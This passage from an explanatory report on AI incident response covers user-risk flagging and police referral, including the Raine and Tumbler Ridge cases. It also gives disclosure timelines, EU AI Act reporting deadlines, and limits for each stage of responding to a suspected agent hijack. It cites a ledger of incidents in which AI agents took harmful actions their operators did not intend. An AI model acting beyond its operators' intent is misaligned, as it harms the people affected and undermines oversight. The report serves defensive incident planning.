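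### When the alert is about a person

A detector may also flag a conversation because the user seems to be in danger or dangerous to others, in which case containment involves more than switching off a tool.

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California. They allege that its systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90% confidence, but that nobody intervened. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. If the allegation about the flags is correct, the system repeatedly detected the danger, and the failure was in the response. A risk score for each account helps only if someone is responsible for acting on it.

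OpenAI banned a flagged account in 2025, months before its user carried out a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. Staff considered telling the police but decided that the conversations did not show a credible and imminent plan. Tom's Hardware reports that British Columbia has since sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the use of the technology in relation to the shooting. A ban can prevent further use of an account, but it does not stop the person from acting elsewhere, and the company can no longer see later warning signs on that account.

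OpenAI argues against referring more users to the police on the grounds that unnecessary referrals invade privacy and can distress young people and their families. This argument is stronger because very few users plan attacks. Suppose 20 of 100 million users are planning an attack, and a detector has 80% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.01%. It flags 16 of the planners and 10,000 other people. If trained reviewers then keep 90% of the true alerts and reject 99% of the false ones, about 14 planners remain, along with 100 people who were not planning an attack.

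Whether a chance to stop 14 attacks is worth 100 unjustified police visits is partly a moral question, which the cost rule for refunds can't settle. The people harmed by a false referral are not the people protected by a correct one. Referring more people might also make users less willing to discuss violent or suicidal thoughts, which would remove both the evidence and a chance to offer help. But a company that refers only clearly imminent threats can miss a real plan while its details are still vague. A company can also take steps short of referral, such as a second review by a specialist or renewed review if the person opens another account.

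### How long disclosure usually takes

Manifold Security, which sells security for AI systems, has collected 59 publicly reported incidents from between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports a median of 70 days from the first action to disclosure. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version.

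The median isn't an estimate for all incidents, because a vendor selected the cases and the ledger leaves out undisclosed incidents. It also misses recent incidents that will become public only after a long delay, which makes the typical wait look shorter than it is. The 70 days include both the time taken to notice an incident and any time it was deliberately kept private, so we can't tell from the figure which stage was slow.

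By the same measure, OpenAI took ten days to disclose its role in the Hugging Face intrusion, counting from 11 July. The Medicare breach became public after 97 days.

### Deadlines in the EU AI Act

Article 73 of the EU AI Act sets legal limits for one part of the response. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they occurred:

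| Incident | Latest report after the provider or deployer becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

These deadlines are maximums, and the provider must report sooner if it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must meet the deadline even if its investigation is unfinished, but it may send an incomplete first report and add the details later.

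The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which also delays this duty in practice. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An assistant that answers customers and issues refunds would probably not count as high-risk.

If OpenAI had followed the 15-day limit in the Medicare case, it would have sent its email by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. But the limit runs only from when somebody becomes aware of the incident, so the 54 days before that would not have counted. A company with no monitoring could leave an incident undetected for months without missing a deadline.

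### Limits for each stage

The company therefore needs its own limits for the earlier stages, along with a default action if staff miss one. For a suspected hijack that may already have sent data out, they could be:

| Stage | Limit | If the limit passes |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 30 minutes after the trace ends | A separate check warns staff that the monitor has failed |
| Triage | 30 minutes after the alert | Software suspends the tool involved |
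| Containment | 5 minutes after the decision to act | The engineer on call revokes the tool's credentials |
| Attribution | One working day | The tool stays suspended |
| Notification | 24 hours after staff confirm that outsiders are affected | The head of security sends what the company knows so far |

The company should notify a named contact at the supplier, ask that person to confirm receipt, and telephone if no reply comes. It can collect these contacts for its main suppliers in advance.

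To test the time limits, the company can plant an incident at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and time each stage separately. Some of the planted incidents should have an easy innocent explanation, such as a security exercise scheduled for the same night. Even if staff meet every limit in 20 drills, their failure rate could still be as high as about 15% by the rule of three, so the company should keep running drills.
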